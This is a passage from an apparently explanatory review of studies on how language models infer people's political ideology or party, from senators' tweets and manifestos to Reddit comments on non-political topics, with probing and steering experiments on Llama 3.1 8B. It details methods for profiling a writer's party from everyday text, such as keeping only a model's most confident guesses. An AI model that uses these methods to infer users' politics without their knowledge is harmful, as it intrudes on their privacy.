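The correlations are very high for politicians. O'Hagan and Schein's scores for senators correlated at 0.97 with DW-NOMINATE, as did Wu and colleagues' scores. Le Mens and Gallego, who used only the text of senators' tweets, report correlations above 0.90 for the best models.

Much of the overall correlation comes from telling Democrats and Republicans apart, which is easy in today's Congress. Suppose the averages of two equally large parties are six times as far apart as the typical spread within each party. Giving every Democrat one score and every Republican another would then produce a correlation of about 0.95 with the true positions, without ranking anyone within a party. The correlations within each party are therefore more informative. Wu and colleagues found correlations of 0.84 among Democrats and 0.65 among Republicans, while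 O'Hagan and Schein found 0.83 and 0.72.

Some of the gap may come from flaws in NOMINATE. Wu and colleagues' scale ranked Bernie Sanders as the most liberal senator, as did political activists in a survey. DW-NOMINATE put him nearer the centre because he sometimes voted against the Democrats. Wu and colleagues' scores also predicted the activists' overall rankings better than DW-NOMINATE did.

The usual benchmark for placing party manifestos is a survey of experts on each country. *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts through Natural Language Understanding* (Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues, 2025) placed 235 manifestos in 21 languages on six issues. Because some manifestos were over 150 pages long, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each first summarized what a manifesto said about each issue. Each model then scored all three summaries from 1 to 7, with and without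 worked examples. The final placement was the average of these scores, of which there were up to 18 for each manifesto and issue.

Most of the correlations with the expert surveys were between 0.87 and 0.92. That is about as high as they could go. When Benoit and colleagues randomly split the experts into two groups, the groups' average ratings correlated with each other at only about 0.90.

The exception was decentralisation, on which the models agreed much less with the experts. Almost every manifesto favours giving more power to regions, whatever the party intends to do, so the text contains little that distinguishes the parties, while the experts could draw on the parties' behaviour.

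Newer models have produced similar results. Benoit and colleagues repeated their analysis three months later, and then with three open-weight models, and got nearly the same positions on most issues. In October 2026, Denney and DiGiuseppe reran part of Le Mens and Gallego's work, using 18 British manifestos and 36 European Parliament speeches on coal subsidies.

| Correlation with human coders | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-6 Luna (2026) | Qwen3.8-27B (2026) |
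|---|---|---|---|
| Manifestos, economic policy | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Manifestos, social policy | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Speeches on coal subsidies | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Little room for improvement remained. Qwen3.8-27B is small enough for a researcher to run on local hardware, so placing a party on a scale no longer requires a leading company's best model. But the samples are small and the manifestos come from only three parties, so most of the variation is again between parties.

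### How well they place ordinary people

There is less evidence on people outside politics. Burnham scored the ideology of 10,000 Twitter users from six months of their tweets around the 2020 election. The scores correlated at 0.90 with those from the benchmark, Tweetscores, which infers a user's ideology from their Twitter network instead of their words.

Burnham then looked at the 100 users on whom the methods disagreed most. A research assistant read 25 political tweets by each and judged whether the user was liberal, moderate or conservative. Semantic Scaling correlated with these judgements at 0.75 and Tweetscores at 0.18. This comparison gives Semantic Scaling an advantage, because the assistant read the same kind of evidence that the method uses. Nobody asked these users about their own politics, and the earlier comparison of tweets with survey answers showed that people can misjudge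 an author's beliefs from tweets.

The users were unusually political, because each needed at least 15 posts about parties or political figures and 15 about policy to qualify. The result therefore applies to people who argue about politics in public, not to ordinary forum users who rarely mention it.

### Reading the text or remembering the author

The main objection to the results on politicians is that the model may be recalling facts about them from training rather than inferring their ideology from their writing. Its training data includes thousands of articles about Bernie Sanders, so it could place him on the left without seeing any of his tweets.

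Some studies supply only names, so the model has to rely on what it already knows about those people. Wu and colleagues gave ChatGPT each senator's name, party and state. They argue that it wasn't repeating DW-NOMINATE, because it placed Sanders differently and put the Democrat Joe Manchin to the right of the Republican Susan Collins. That is good evidence that it wasn't copying one published scale, but it was still drawing on the senators' reputations. An assistant can't do that for Carol, because no newspaper has written about her.

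Models can place political parties on a left–right scale fairly accurately from their names alone. Denney and DiGiuseppe gave models pairs of European party names, asked which party was further right and fitted a Bradley–Terry scale to the answers. Averaged over eight election years, the scale's correlation with expert placements was 0.84 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.88 for Jev, the specialised model that picks from fixed options. Denney and DiGiuseppe note that the expert ratings were public before the models were trained, so the models may partly be reproducing those ratings.

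A model's classification can also depend more on a name than on the text. Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra (2025), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, had GPT-4o classify news articles as liberal, neutral or conservative. On one dataset, its accuracy was 50% with only the headline, 88% with only the outlet's name, and 74% with both. A politician's name could have a similar effect, though this study tested news articles, not people. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) reports that party labels sway how models classify political statements, as earlier research had found with human coders.

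To check whether party names influenced the scores, Benoit and colleagues deleted every party name from their summaries and had GPT-4o score them again. The new scores correlated at 0.99 with the old ones, but more than half of the summaries had no party names to delete. The models that wrote the summaries had also seen the full manifestos, names included, and GPT-4o in particular sometimes filled a gap by guessing a party's position from its general ideology. The test therefore makes it unlikely that names affected the final scoring, but it can't rule out an effect on the summaries.

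Benoit and colleagues' results on decentralisation are more convincing because the models' answers followed the manifestos rather than the experts. If the models had been reproducing memorised expert opinions of each party, their answers should have matched the experts on that issue as well.

Another reply is to test the model on texts it can't have seen. Le Mens and Gallego had 597 people rate 900 tweets by members of Congress, all written after the end of GPT-4's training data. Neither the raters nor the models saw the author's name. The best models' scores correlated very highly with the average human rating, including among tweets from the same party, and were about as accurate as the average of four human raters. The argument is sound for GPT-4 but weaker for GPT-4 Turbo, whose training data ran until December 2023 and could have included the tweets.

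O'Hagan and Schein tested GPT-4 on texts they invented. In one set, a student called Kyle mentions a new community garden at dinner and a parent mutters "these people". In some versions the parent then complains about having to work while others garden, and in others about homeless people losing a place to sleep. No single word reveals the parent's politics, yet GPT-4 placed the 24 versions much as O'Hagan and Schein did. Because the texts were invented, GPT-4 could not have recognized a real author and recalled their politics, but O'Hagan and Schein were also the only people who judged where each version belonged.

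Burnham's test on Twitter users is the most relevant to an assistant. Few of those users are likely to have been famous, and the model labelled one post at a time without having to place its author. Together, these tests show that models can infer a political position from text. They don't show how much the senators' reputations contributed to the model's 0.97, so we can't use that figure to estimate how well a model would place an unknown author.

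### What one number leaves out

Carol's views on guns and immigration are not moderate, although an ideal point of 0.09 suggests they are. An assistant that used the number to guess Carol's view on either issue would do little better than chance. Using a separate scale for each issue avoids this problem. When Wu and colleagues asked which of two senators was more likely to support gun control, Sanders ranked in the middle of the Democrats. On an abortion scale, the Republicans Collins and Lisa Murkowski ranked among the Democrats. These scales were also better than ideology alone at predicting campaign groups' ratings of the senators.

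Political scientists often use at least two dimensions, one for economics and one for social questions. *Comparing Architectures for Supervised Political Scaling* (2026) has a model label each sentence of a manifesto twice, once as left or right and once on the GAL-TAN scale, which runs from green, alternative and libertarian positions to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist ones.

A single scale can also mix policy views with dislike of the other party. In Burnham's data, the median user posted 132 tweets about Donald Trump in six months and two about abortion. Burnham therefore built one scale for feelings about parties and politicians and another for policy. The feelings scale correlated with Tweetscores at 0.90, as high as the combined scale, while the policy scale correlated at 0.82. Users were less divided on policy than in their feelings. Someone who often posts contempt for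 Republicans may therefore appear far to the left even if they agree with Republicans on several issues.

When Semantic Scaling placed members of Congress using every topic, the progressive group called the Squad came out nearer the centre than its reputation suggests, much as it does in DW-NOMINATE. This happened because its members often criticise Democratic leaders, which the model counted as a conservative signal. On separate scales, they were more hostile to Republicans than the average Democrat and less warm towards their own party. *Concept-Guided Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Pairwise Comparison Scoring of Texts* (2023) measures only dislike, by asking which of two tweets shows more aversion to a given party.

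Outside the United States, "left" and "right" may have different meanings from the ones a model applies. O'Hagan and Schein found that GPT-3.5 treated "left/right" and "liberal/conservative" as almost the same scale when the prompt mentioned American politicians. Many European parties don't hold the same position on both scales. Denmark's Social Democrats, for example, support a generous welfare state and strict immigration rules, so a single scale could place them beside a party that is moderate on both issues.

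The best models handled European Parliament speeches in ten languages well, but Le Mens and Gallego found that some models were more accurate in some languages than in others. A comparison of Polish and Spanish users could therefore show a political difference that comes partly from the model. Defining the scale clearly can make scores more consistent. When O'Hagan and Schein asked for positions between "libertarian" and "authoritarian", the scores for a single senator often fell into separate clusters, as if the model was switching between two meanings of the words. The clusters often disappeared once the prompt explained the scale.

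## Guessing party from writing that is not about politics

Carol, the invented Republican voter, might write mostly about her garden, her church and her pickup truck. The methods described so far could use almost none of that writing.

Writing that is not about politics may still hint at the writer's party, because party is correlated with religion, age, region and taste. An American who often writes about church is more likely than average to be a Republican, though many Democrats go to church too. A model could infer party directly from such writing, or it could first guess something else about the writer and infer party from that. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that even simple classifiers can often predict a Reddit user's gender, country or personality type from comments more accurately than a naive guess would, although the results vary a lot between forums.

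### A test on debates and Reddit comments

Lee and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a language model can guess a person's party from non-political writing. Their first dataset comes from Debate.org, a website where two people argued for and against a proposition. It includes 3,511 self-declared Republicans and Democrats, who took part in 18,602 debates. Everything one person wrote in a debate counts as one text, for a total of 22,265. The person who started each debate filed it under one of 23 categories, and the researchers treated every category except "Politics" as non-political.

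For their second dataset, they labelled 993 Reddit users Republican and 999 Democratic, based on upvotes in r/Conservative or r/democrats. They collected up to 100 recent comments by each person and removed any from those two forums, which would have revealed the person's party. Most Reddit comments are a few words long, so they joined each person's comments in the same forum into one text. GPT-4o then sorted the forums into the same 23 categories based on their descriptions.

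Lee and colleagues gave each text to GPT-4o and to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024. They asked each model whether the writer was closer to the Republican or the Democratic Party, without allowing "neither" as an answer, and how confident it was from 1 to 5. For comparison, they also trained older kinds of classifier on part of each dataset.

| Macro-F1 for single texts | Debate.org | Reddit |
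|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all texts | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all texts | 0.619 | 0.534 |
| GPT-4o, non-political texts | 0.619 | 0.606 |
| Best trained classifier, non-political texts | 0.612 | 0.579 |

Random guessing would score about 0.5, so one non-political text supports only a weak guess, right roughly six times in ten. GPT-4o had little advantage over the trained classifiers on single texts. The paper's main text compares GPT-4o's scores on all texts with the classifiers' scores of 0.612 and 0.579 on non-political texts only. When both are scored on the same kind of text, GPT-4o's lead on Debate.org is not statistically significant. The bigger difference is that GPT-4o needed only a short prompt, while the classifiers needed thousands of texts with known answers.

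### Combining several texts into one guess

Most people leave more than one text behind. Lee and colleagues tried three ways of turning the guesses about a person's texts into a single guess about the person, which is user-level inference:

- **Majority vote.** The person gets whichever party the model guessed most often.
- **Confidence-weighted average.** Each guess counts in proportion to the model's confidence in it.
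- **Highest confidence only.** The model's most confident guesses about that person take a majority vote, and the rest are ignored.

The weighted average has a simple formula. Let yₖ be 1 if the model guesses "Republican" for text k and 0 if it guesses "Democratic", and let cₖ be its confidence:

score = (c₁y₁ + c₂y₂ + …) ÷ (c₁ + c₂ + …)

A score above 0.5 makes the person a Republican. Suppose a model reads five of Carol's texts:

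| Subject of the text | Guess | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | Democratic | 1 |
| Her cats | Democratic | 1 |
| Crime novels | Democratic | 2 |
| Pickup trucks | Republican | 2 |
| Her church | Republican | 5 |

A majority vote classifies her as a Democrat, three to two. The weighted average is (2 + 5) ÷ 11, or 0.64, which classifies her as a Republican, as does the single most confident guess.

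Using only the most confident guesses usually worked best. With that method and only non-political texts, GPT-4o scored 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit. The method used an average of only 1.6 of 5.4 texts per person on Debate.org and 2.4 of 21 on Reddit. The gain therefore comes mostly from finding the few texts that reveal a person's party, rather than from combining many weak clues.

This makes the method less reliable for people with unusual combinations of views. If Carol also wrote in a health forum that abortion should stay legal, the model might well answer "Democratic" with a confidence of 5. The model's two most confident guesses about her would then cancel out, her weighted score would fall to 7 ÷ 16, or 0.44, and she would be classified as a Democrat.

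The amount of writing also matters. When Lee and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the trained classifiers, they scored only a fifth of the data at a time, and the Reddit score fell from 0.799 to 0.689. It probably fell because each person then had fewer texts, which made a revealing one less likely.

### How non-political the texts were

The Reddit score of 0.799 is close to the 0.829 that GPT-4o reached on openly political forums. The small gap suggests that some of the "non-political" forums were in fact political, and the list of forums confirms this. GPT-4o had filed r/climateskeptics under science, r/AskLibertarians under philosophy and r/MarchAgainstNazis under society. Debate.org has the same problem, because a debate about abortion could be filed under health.

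Lee and colleagues checked how much this mattered. They trained a classifier to recognise political texts, using half of the people, and then removed every supposedly non-political text by the other half that looked political to it. GPT-4o's scores on the remaining texts were:

| Macro-F1 after the stricter filter | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Single text | 0.608 | 0.578 |
| Majority vote | 0.645 | 0.613 |
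| Confidence-weighted average | 0.673 | 0.709 |
| Highest confidence only | 0.670 | 0.722 |

Filtering out political texts barely changed the best result on Debate.org but lowered the best result on Reddit by almost 0.08. Some political texts probably remained, because the filter was unreliable, with a macro-F1 for detecting them of 0.80 on Debate.org and 0.67 on Reddit. About 0.7 is therefore a better estimate than 0.8 for people writing about other things, and even that may be somewhat too high.

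Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.528 on single Reddit texts, which is close to chance, but a surprisingly high 0.745 using only its most confident guesses. Anyone with a decent home computer can run a model of that size, so a company can't prevent this kind of inference by making its own models refuse.

### Why one person's texts are not independent evidence

In theory, combining weak guesses can do much better than this. Suppose a model makes nine guesses about someone, each right 62% of the time, and its errors are independent, so that a mistake on one text makes a mistake on the next no more likely. The majority is right if at least five guesses are:

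P(majority right) = sum over k = 5 to 9 of C(9, k) × 0.62ᵏ × 0.38⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.77

Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the nine guesses are right. With 99 such guesses instead of nine, the majority would be right about 99% of the time.

The errors are correlated because all nine texts come from the same person. For example, a Republican who is a young vegetarian cyclist in Seattle may write posts about tofu, bike lanes and the local music scene. Each post may suggest a Democrat for the same underlying reason, so reading more of them makes the model more confident in the wrong answer.

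Suppose instead that 70% of people write much like others in their party, and the model classifies 74% of their texts correctly. The other 30% write more like the opposing party, and the model classifies only 34% of their texts correctly. Its average accuracy is still 62%, but a majority vote over nine texts per person is now right for only 71% of people. With a thousand texts per person, it would be right for 70%, because the model would correctly identify everyone in the larger group and nobody in the smaller one.

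The Reddit results fit this picture. After the stricter filter, a single guess scored 0.578 and a majority vote 0.613. Before that filter, people had 21 non-political texts on average, and even 11 independent guesses of that quality would give a correct majority about 70% of the time. (This is a rough comparison, since some people had far fewer texts than others and F1 is not quite the same as accuracy.)

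An assistant that remembers a user's chats for a year would have the same limit. Its guess would become more stable, but it could settle on the wrong party for an atypical user.

### The topics and words that reveal a party

Party is much easier to guess from writing on some subjects than on others. On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.742 for people's texts on religion, nearly as high as the 0.750 for texts on politics. Science and health followed, at 0.698 and 0.687. Sport, music, fashion and films revealed the least. The pattern was similar for both models and on both websites. GPT-4o's category scores on Debate.org correlated at 0.67 with those on Reddit.

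To find the reason, Lee and colleagues measured how close each category was to politics. On Debate.org, scores were higher for categories whose texts resembled political ones (a correlation of 0.57) and for categories that shared more users with politics (0.63). People may be discussing partly political topics under other headings, or people who argue about politics may use the same vocabulary in everything else they write. Because the two measures overlap, the data cannot separate these explanations.

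Lee and colleagues scored each word by averaging GPT-4o's confidence over all the texts in a category that contained it. In car forums, "car" ranked near the bottom and "Tesla" near the top. "Taylor Swift" ranked high in music, "boomer" in entertainment and "climate" in science, while "space" ranked low in science and "foods" in health. Guesses were also right more often for texts with high-ranking words.

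These words can help in different ways. Democrats used "Taylor Swift", "EV" and "Rivian" (a maker of electric trucks) much more than Republicans did, so merely mentioning them is evidence of party. Both parties used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally often, so the model must have relied on the writer's stance on those issues, even though the text was labeled as health or economics.

Lee and colleagues only measured which words went along with confident guesses, so the rankings don't prove that any particular word changed a guess. A comment that mentions Taylor Swift may contain other clues, and GPT-4o may have responded to those instead. The study did not test this by removing the name and asking again.

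### From committed partisans to ordinary users

Everyone in these two datasets had shown a party preference. Only about 8% of the 42,906 debaters in the full Debate.org dataset had named one of the two main parties, and the Reddit users were active and popular in a partisan forum. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for people less willing to signal their politics, and older research gives good reason to expect lower scores for them.

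Cohen and Ruths found that classifiers did much worse on people who mentioned politics without announcing a side than on politicians. Accuracy for people who stated a political identity in their profile fell in between, at 84%. Even the hardest group to classify posted more about politics than most users do. Cohen and Ruths drew this group from 10,000 randomly chosen users and could label only about 3% of them, because hardly any of the others had posted enough about politics for readers to judge.

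The 11% accuracy given in the first section, for a classifier trained on politicians and tested on users who didn't announce a side, is probably wrong. The paper's text gives that figure, but its table of results implies 54% or 66%, depending on how one reads it. An accuracy of 11% on a two-way choice would also be very strange, since reversing every answer would make the classifier 89% accurate. The classifier is less accurate on other users than on politicians, but its accuracy only falls towards chance.

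*Beyond Binary Labels* avoided the need for political posts by recruiting 3,938 Americans through a survey, asking for their ideology on a seven-point scale and downloading their tweets. For comparison, it added 13,651 users who followed four prominent politicians on one side and none of four on the other, which is how many earlier studies had found their partisans. The best classifier that used only political words had these results:

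| Groups the classifier had to tell apart | AUC |
|---|---|
| Followers of liberal and of conservative politicians | 0.97 |
| Very liberal and very conservative | 0.79 |
| Liberal and conservative | 0.68 |
| Moderately liberal and moderately conservative | 0.59 |

Accuracy on the same task fell from nearly perfect to only slightly better than a coin toss as the people became more moderate. A classifier that had to place people on the full seven-point scale was right 27.6% of the time, compared with 19.6% for always giving the most common answer.

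The classifiers had less to use in moderates' writing. Political words made up nearly 3% of what the politicians' followers wrote, about 0.8% for people at either end of the seven-point scale, and 0.4% for those in the middle. Very conservative users also wrote more about God and family than very liberal ones. Moderate conservatives used more religious words than moderate liberals, but most differences in non-political language were smaller between these two groups.

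*Top Gear or Black Mirror* (Kurnaz and Hale, 2022) reached a more optimistic conclusion in Britain. The study used people who had tweeted their results from an online quiz that matches voters to parties, and labelled each person left or right by whether they matched more closely with Labour or the Conservatives. The researchers then removed every tweet containing any of 433 political words and trained classifiers on the rest. The F1 score was 0.70, against 0.81 for the same people's political tweets. A classifier trained on the political tweets did no better than chance on the others, so the two kinds of tweets revealed people's leanings through different cues.

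Kurnaz and Hale also had the classifier return "unknown" when its confidence was low. For the best model on non-political tweets, this raised F1 from 0.77 to 0.90 but left 56% of people unclassified. The approach is sensible because anyone using the guesses can ignore the doubtful ones. But the evidence for the 0.90 is weak, because the test set had only about 146 people and the score covers roughly 64 of them. Raising the required probability from 0.50 to 0.51 also excluded more than half of the people, so the classifier had little confidence in most of its answers.

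The researchers found almost no relationship between how political a person's tweets were and the probability that the classifier reported (a correlation of 0.15). They take this as a sign that people show signs of their politics whether or not they tweet about it. This is weak evidence against the idea that less political people are harder to classify, because the probability measures the classifier's confidence, not whether it was right, and everyone in the sample cared enough about politics to take a voting quiz and publish the result.

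### Tests on ordinary people with language models

A current language model should do better than these classifiers, which mostly counted words. It can recognise an obscure singer and interpret a joke or a phrase that appears only once. But it can't recover information that isn't in the text. Nobody knows how much of the gap in accuracy between partisans and moderates arises because classifiers miss clues, and how much because the text contains too few. The study by Lee and colleagues doesn't answer this, because it left out moderates and used models from 2024.

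The closest test on a broader group comes from Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*. They gave GPT-4o and o3 only the X usernames of 1,384 people from several countries, who had reported their politics in a 2018 survey. The models looked up the accounts and guessed each person's age, gender, social class and politics. Alizadeh and colleagues describe the accuracy across these traits as moderate to high. But the models could also use names, photographs, biographies and political posts, so the result doesn't show what non-political writing reveals.

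The researchers also created 48 fake accounts and varied what each profile showed. X suspended 21 of them. For the remaining accounts, the models relied on names and profile pictures to guess politics. This bias largely disappeared with the real accounts, which were older and more active. When there is little to read, a model may fall back on stereotypes about what a liberal or a conservative looks like.

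Other large studies use easier cases. Cerina and Duch (2026), in *Artificially intelligent opinion polling*, had a language model label people's voting behaviour from their posts before the 2020 election. Its labels tended to agree with those of human raters, but they chose accounts that had recently posted about the candidates. *Party Prediction for Twitter* (2023) points out that almost all earlier methods used samples of people who discuss politics. It describes one exception, a 2020 method that correctly classified 78% of some 42,000 users whose official party registration was known. That method relied on the news articles people shared, which are a much stronger clue than comments about cars or cooking.

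Chats with an assistant could contain even fewer clues. In a sample reply from *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), the chatbot declines to guess a person's politics because nothing political had come up.

### Cues that change with time and place

A cue's political meaning can change quickly. Taylor Swift endorsed Kamala Harris in September 2024, the month Lee and colleagues began collecting their Reddit data, and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, had endorsed Donald Trump that July. A comment praising Tesla might have suggested a Democrat worried about the climate in 2018, but by 2025 it could suggest a Republican. Lee and colleagues think the spread of politics into everyday tastes may explain why posts about entertainment revealed more about people's politics on Reddit than on Debate.org, where the data end in 2018.

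A model learns most of these associations in training, and GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, before either endorsement. If it correctly guessed a writer's party from a new comment, it relied on older associations or on the rest of the comment. A model's political associations for a celebrity or a brand can therefore become outdated, and so can a profile that an assistant built from chats two years ago.

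The dates also help show whether the model infers party from the texts or has memorized facts about the writers. Debate.org was public for years, so GPT-4o may have been trained on some of the debates, perhaps along with the debaters' profiles. It is unlikely to have been trained on comments from late 2024. Lee and colleagues note that they cannot rule out other hidden influences, because the companies don't disclose their models' training data.

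Their data are also entirely American and in English, and many cues don't work in other countries. Among Kurnaz and Hale's British users, 35% of those on the right and 15% of those on the left followed Jeremy Clarkson, a former presenter of the motoring show *Top Gear*. Charlie Brooker, the creator of the television series *Black Mirror*, was followed by 8% of those on the right and 30% of those on the left. Most Americans who write about either man probably reveal nothing about their party. Even the British users differed only slightly in what they wrote about. Football and plastic pollution were a little more common on the right and gardening on the left, but most of these differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

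*Expressing One's Identity Online* (2025) found old national mottos in the X biographies of many right-wing users in Italy and France. People across the political spectrum had used one of these mottos during the twentieth century, so a model trained only on examples of that older use would not link it to the right.

Two-party labels sometimes don't fit, since they cover most American voters but few Germans. *A political cartography of news sharing* (2025) argues that describing politics in Germany and most other European countries takes at least two dimensions. Training on local material can help. *Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts* (2026) trained a classifier on the German left–right scale, using parliamentary speeches and other texts, and it reached an accuracy of 0.864 on tweets when it had at least 100 words. However, those tweets came from politicians, who are the easiest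 people to classify in any country.

General-purpose assistants may apply American assumptions unless the prompt indicates otherwise. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, ChatGPT received the political opinions of made-up users but not their country. Its answers mostly assumed that the users lived in the United States, to the point of recommending church attendance. That assumption was reasonable in this case because the opinions concerned issues that divide American parties. It would be less reasonable for a user in Poland or Brazil who mentions church, guns or an electric car.

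## How partisan information is held inside a model

Models made every guess described so far because someone asked them to. Researchers can also examine the calculations behind an answer if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. If those calculations contain information about a writer's party even when nobody has asked about it, that information could affect the model's answers on other subjects.

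### Layers, activations and probes

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a series of layers. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and uses lists of 4,096 numbers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and a second step transforms the result. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to choose the next token. The numbers in these lists are the model's activations.

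A concept such as party usually corresponds to a combination of many activations rather than to one. A probe is a simple classifier that searches for such a combination. The researcher runs labelled texts through the model, records the activations at one layer and trains the probe on them, leaving the model itself unchanged. Most probes use logistic regression:

P(Republican) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

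Here h is the list of activations, w is an equally long list of weights, and w · h is short for w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … The constant b shifts the cutoff. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. For example, if the activations are 2 and −1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.5, and b is −0.1, then w · h + b is 1.0 and the probability is 0.73.

We can picture h as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions and w as a direction in that space. The dot product w · h measures how far the point lies along that direction.

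### A party direction in Llama 3.1 8B

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) looked for a party direction in Llama's activations using 190,491 congressional tweets posted between 2016 and 2023. Tam's follow-up, *The Neutral Mask*, uses the same tweets. When asked directly which party a tweet's author belonged to, Llama was right 64.4% of the time. Tam then recorded the activations at the last token of each tweet and trained a separate probe for every layer.

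| Layer | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.53–0.70 |
| 5–13 | 0.67–0.89 |
| 14 | above 0.92 |
| 18 | 0.935 |
| Last | about 0.945 |

Tam interprets this as an abstract political representation that forms in the middle layers and then stays stable. Part of the early rise may have a simpler cause. At the start, the last token's list describes only that token, so the probe has almost no information to use until attention adds some from the rest of the tweet.

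The paper's headline AUC for layer 18 is 0.945, from scoring the tweets along the learned direction. The 0.935 in the table is a more cautious estimate because it comes from cross-validation, which scores each tweet with a probe trained on other tweets.

Tam also used an easier method to get a direction, taking the difference between the average activations for Republican and Democratic tweets. At layer 18, this direction reached an AUC of only 0.715. Tam takes the gap between this result and the probe's as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions, but the probe also uses a single direction, so the gap can't show that by itself.

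A likelier reason is that the difference of means doesn't account for noise. Suppose two activations are each one unit higher on average for Republicans. The first has a standard deviation of 1, while the second also depends on the tweet's length and has a standard deviation of 5. The difference of means weights them equally, so variation in length obscures the party signal and the AUC is about 0.61. A probe learns to give the second activation much less weight and reaches about 0.76.

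### Whether the model holds more than its answers reveal

Tam compares an accuracy of 64.4% with an AUC of 0.945 and concludes that the model encodes much more partisan information than its output shows. However, AUC is usually higher than accuracy for the same set of scores.

Suppose 36% of the tweets reveal nothing about party, like the "Happy Festivus" that Senator Rand Paul posts every December, and a probe classifies the rest perfectly. It gets half of the uninformative tweets right by chance, so its accuracy is 82%. Its AUC is 0.935, because it has to guess between a Republican's tweet and a Democrat's only when both are uninformative, which happens in 13% of pairs. If each party's scores follow a bell curve instead, an AUC of 0.935 corresponds to an accuracy of about 86%. The fair comparison is therefore between 64% and roughly 82% to 86%.

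The model's direct answers may also be less accurate because of a badly placed cutoff. If Llama outputs "Democrat" too often, it will misclassify many Republicans even if it gives "Republican" a higher probability for their tweets than for Democrats' tweets. Computing an AUC from the probabilities of the two answers would show how much the cutoff matters, but Tam doesn't report one.

The probe also had an advantage over the prompt, because it learned from about 150,000 labelled tweets at a time and the prompt contained no examples. Some of what it learned may be patterns in this collection of tweets that the model doesn't associate with party. Activations can't contain more information about an author than the tweet does, so a classifier that only counts words might do nearly as well if trained on the same labels.

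Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes scoring probes against that possibility. The floor is what a classifier achieves from simple features of the text, and the ceiling is the best score the full text allows:

share of the available gain = (probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

Tam does not report how well counting words alone would do on the congressional tweets, so the probe's score of 0.935 does not show how much the model adds. If counting words scored 0.90 and the maximum were 1, the probe would achieve 35% of the possible gain, but if counting words also scored 0.935, it would achieve none. Some probes easily beat methods based on wording. Garg describes one that learned to separate true from false statements about which number is larger, and then judged Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy. A classifier that relied on wording was at chance on the translations.

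The same politicians may also appear in both the training and the test data. Tam doesn't say whether the split kept each member's tweets together, and a random split would put most members in both sets. A probe trained on one of Paul's Festivus tweets could then label another correctly because it had learned his habit. Testing on politicians who aren't in the training data would prevent this.

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked three small open models to write a statement by each of 552 politicians, almost all of them members of Congress, and recorded the activations just before the statement began. They trained probes on the activations of attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention (Llama 2 7B has 1,024), to predict each politician's DW-NOMINATE score. For politicians left out of training,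 the best predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the true scores, against about 0.15 for probes trained on shuffled scores.

That result doesn't settle the question about tweets, because the prompts contained little besides the politicians' names. The models could have relied on reputation, or even on memorised DW-NOMINATE scores. To check for memorised scores, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without retraining, while the models imitated 400 news outlets. The predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with published ratings of the outlets' slant. The probes were therefore detecting something more general than a list of scores for politicians, but the models could still have relied on the outlets' reputations.

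Llama's activations probably contain more partisan information than its direct answers reveal, because these problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap of about 20 points. But Tam's experiment can't measure how much more.

### Removing and strengthening the direction

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the party direction affects what Llama writes, Tam changed the activations at layer 18 while the model was completing 150 prompts on contested issues. Removing the direction sets the activations' position along it to zero. If w has a length of 1, the formula is:

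h′ = h − (w · h)w

Strengthening pushes the activations towards either the Democratic or the Republican end. Tam's pushes were 15% to 30% of the activations' overall size. With the prompt "Medicare for All would", the Democratic push produced a promise of "more equitable and effective" insurance for every American. The Republican push produced "a nightmare for taxpayers", which the model attributed to a Republican congressman, along with a figure for the tax increase. Tam could find no record of the quotation.

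Pushing Llama along the direction changed its answers to some questions that aren't openly political. When asked for the best places to move to, it suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when pushed toward the Democratic side, and Oklahoma City, Omaha and other affordable cities when pushed toward the Republican side. Its advice on home energy barely changed.

Tam calls the shifts systematic and predictable, but the published examples are less consistent. With the prompt "Repealing Obamacare would", the Republican and Democratic pushes both produced arguments against repeal. With a prompt about adding seats to the Supreme Court, the Republican push produced text that defended enlarging the court, while the Democratic push produced a warning against it. Tam doesn't say how many of the 150 completions moved the expected way. *The Neutral Mask* acknowledges that strengthening sometimes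 had the opposite effect.

Removal was even less reliable. It turned a description of Bernie Sanders into a bland biography, but "Medicare for All would" became "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", which is a conservative argument. Tam suggests three explanations:

- The model's political lean may be spread across its parameters rather than concentrated in one direction.
- Partisanship may occupy several directions, of which the probe found only the main one.
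- Later layers may rebuild what was removed at layer 18.

Two independent studies provide evidence that models hold partisan information along several directions. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) changed activations along directions that predict DW-NOMINATE scores. The changes had the expected effects when the model judged whether texts were biased, but carried over less well when it simulated voters. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues warn that a single axis can mix up separate political concepts.

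Kim and colleagues measured the effect of strengthening more carefully. They changed the most predictive attention heads according to this formula:

x′ = x + ασθ

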